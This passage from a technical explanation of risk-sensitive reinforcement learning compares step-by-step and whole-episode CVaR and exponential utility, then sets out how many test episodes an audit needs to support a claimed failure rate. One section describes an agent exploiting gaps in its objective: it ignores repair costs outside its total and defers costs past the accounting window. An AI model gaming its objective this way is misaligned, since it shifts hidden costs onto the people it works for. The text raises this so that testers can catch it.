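Another way to avoid tracking the running total is to apply the risk measure at each step. The planner takes the CVaR of the reward plus the value of the next state, rather than the average, and works backward one step at a time. This is as simple to compute as expected return, but it optimizes a different goal from the CVaR of the total reward.

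Suppose an agent chooses at each of ten steps between a fair coin toss for a reward of 1 or 0 and a sure reward of 0.1. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of a single toss is 0, so the step-by-step agent always takes the sure reward and ends with 1. Ten tosses would total 5 on average, and even the worst tenth of episodes would average 2.3. The agent is guarding against losing all ten tosses, which would happen in about one in 1,000 episodes.

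In the shop, this approach did worse than ignoring risk. Marthe and colleagues found that a policy based on step-by-step threshold probabilities finished at or below a quarter of the mean profit in 1,540 episodes per million, compared with 111 for the policy with the highest expected profit. With the threshold at half the mean, it finished at or below the threshold in every episode. The step-by-step version of CVaR also produced a lower CVaR for the whole episode, 30.0 instead of 31.5 at α = 0.05.

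Exponential utility without a discount is an exception where the two approaches agree, but they differ when there is a discount. In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) apply the same β at every step and discount the result. They propose two learning algorithms for this objective and prove that both converge. In their example, a risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a loss of 10 at every later step. At γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises expected return keeps taking the risk, while one using their objective avoids it.

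This objective generally differs from the exponential utility of the discounted return, although one part of the paper equates the two. For example, suppose the agent will toss a coin for 11 or 0 ten steps from now, with γ = 0.9 and β = −0.1. The toss is worth 1.41 now under the step-by-step rule and 1.73 under the exponential utility of the discounted return, because the step-by-step rule penalizes distant risks more heavily.

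A step-by-step measure can still suit an owner who cares about short-term swings, such as a bank that monitors its positions daily. But its ease of computation alone doesn't justify using it when the owner cares about whole episodes.

### What an agent can still exploit

Even an exact method optimises only for the total and level that the designer chose. If the level b is higher than every possible return, the shortfall is always b minus the return, so the agent maximises expected return. In the errand example, a level of 16 is enough to make the courier take the bridge every time. If b is too low, many policies have no shortfall, and the agent has no reason to prefer one of them to another. The right level also depends on prices, so the designer has to search for it again when they change.

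The agent ignores any cost that never enters the total. Suppose crossing the bridge wears out the courier's wheels and the workshop bills for repairs at the end of the month. The nightly total leaves out that bill, so even a courier with a perfect CVaR objective doesn't take the repairs into account. The courier also gains by postponing any cost until after nightfall.

Errors in estimating the tail are harder to notice. As with the Sharpe ratio, searching over many candidates inflates the best result, in this case because the search favours policies whose disasters happened not to occur in the data. With 100 episodes per policy and α = 0.05, each CVaR estimate is based on only five episodes.

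### How many episodes an audit needs

To catch these problems, the tester should fix the policy and run it on new episodes not used in training or in choosing b. The tester should then report the distribution of total returns and total costs over complete episodes, including the worst results and the number of episodes used to estimate each tail figure. The reported costs should include those that the agent's own total leaves out.

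For rare failures, the number of episodes matters most. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below p at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough failure-free episodes to bring this chance down to 5%:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

| Claim | Failure-free episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
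| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of failure-free episodes needed to support a claimed failure rate with 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by that rate. Tetteh and Fleming tested each policy for 100 episodes, which even without a failure would support only a claim that the rate is below about 3%. With one failure, a claim of less than 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,740 episodes, and with two it needs about 6,290. The tester should choose the number of episodes beforehand, because adding more until the result looks good makes the confidence level meaningless.

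A good policy can also fail such an audit. One that fails once in 10,000 episodes has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 episodes. To pass reliably, a policy needs a failure rate far below the one being claimed.

These figures hold only if test episodes resemble those the agent will meet in use, and they don't limit how large a loss can be. If running thousands of episodes is impractical, the tester can make dangerous conditions more common in a simulator and correct for this afterwards, as Greenberg and colleagues did in training. The estimate then depends on knowing how common those conditions are in actual use.
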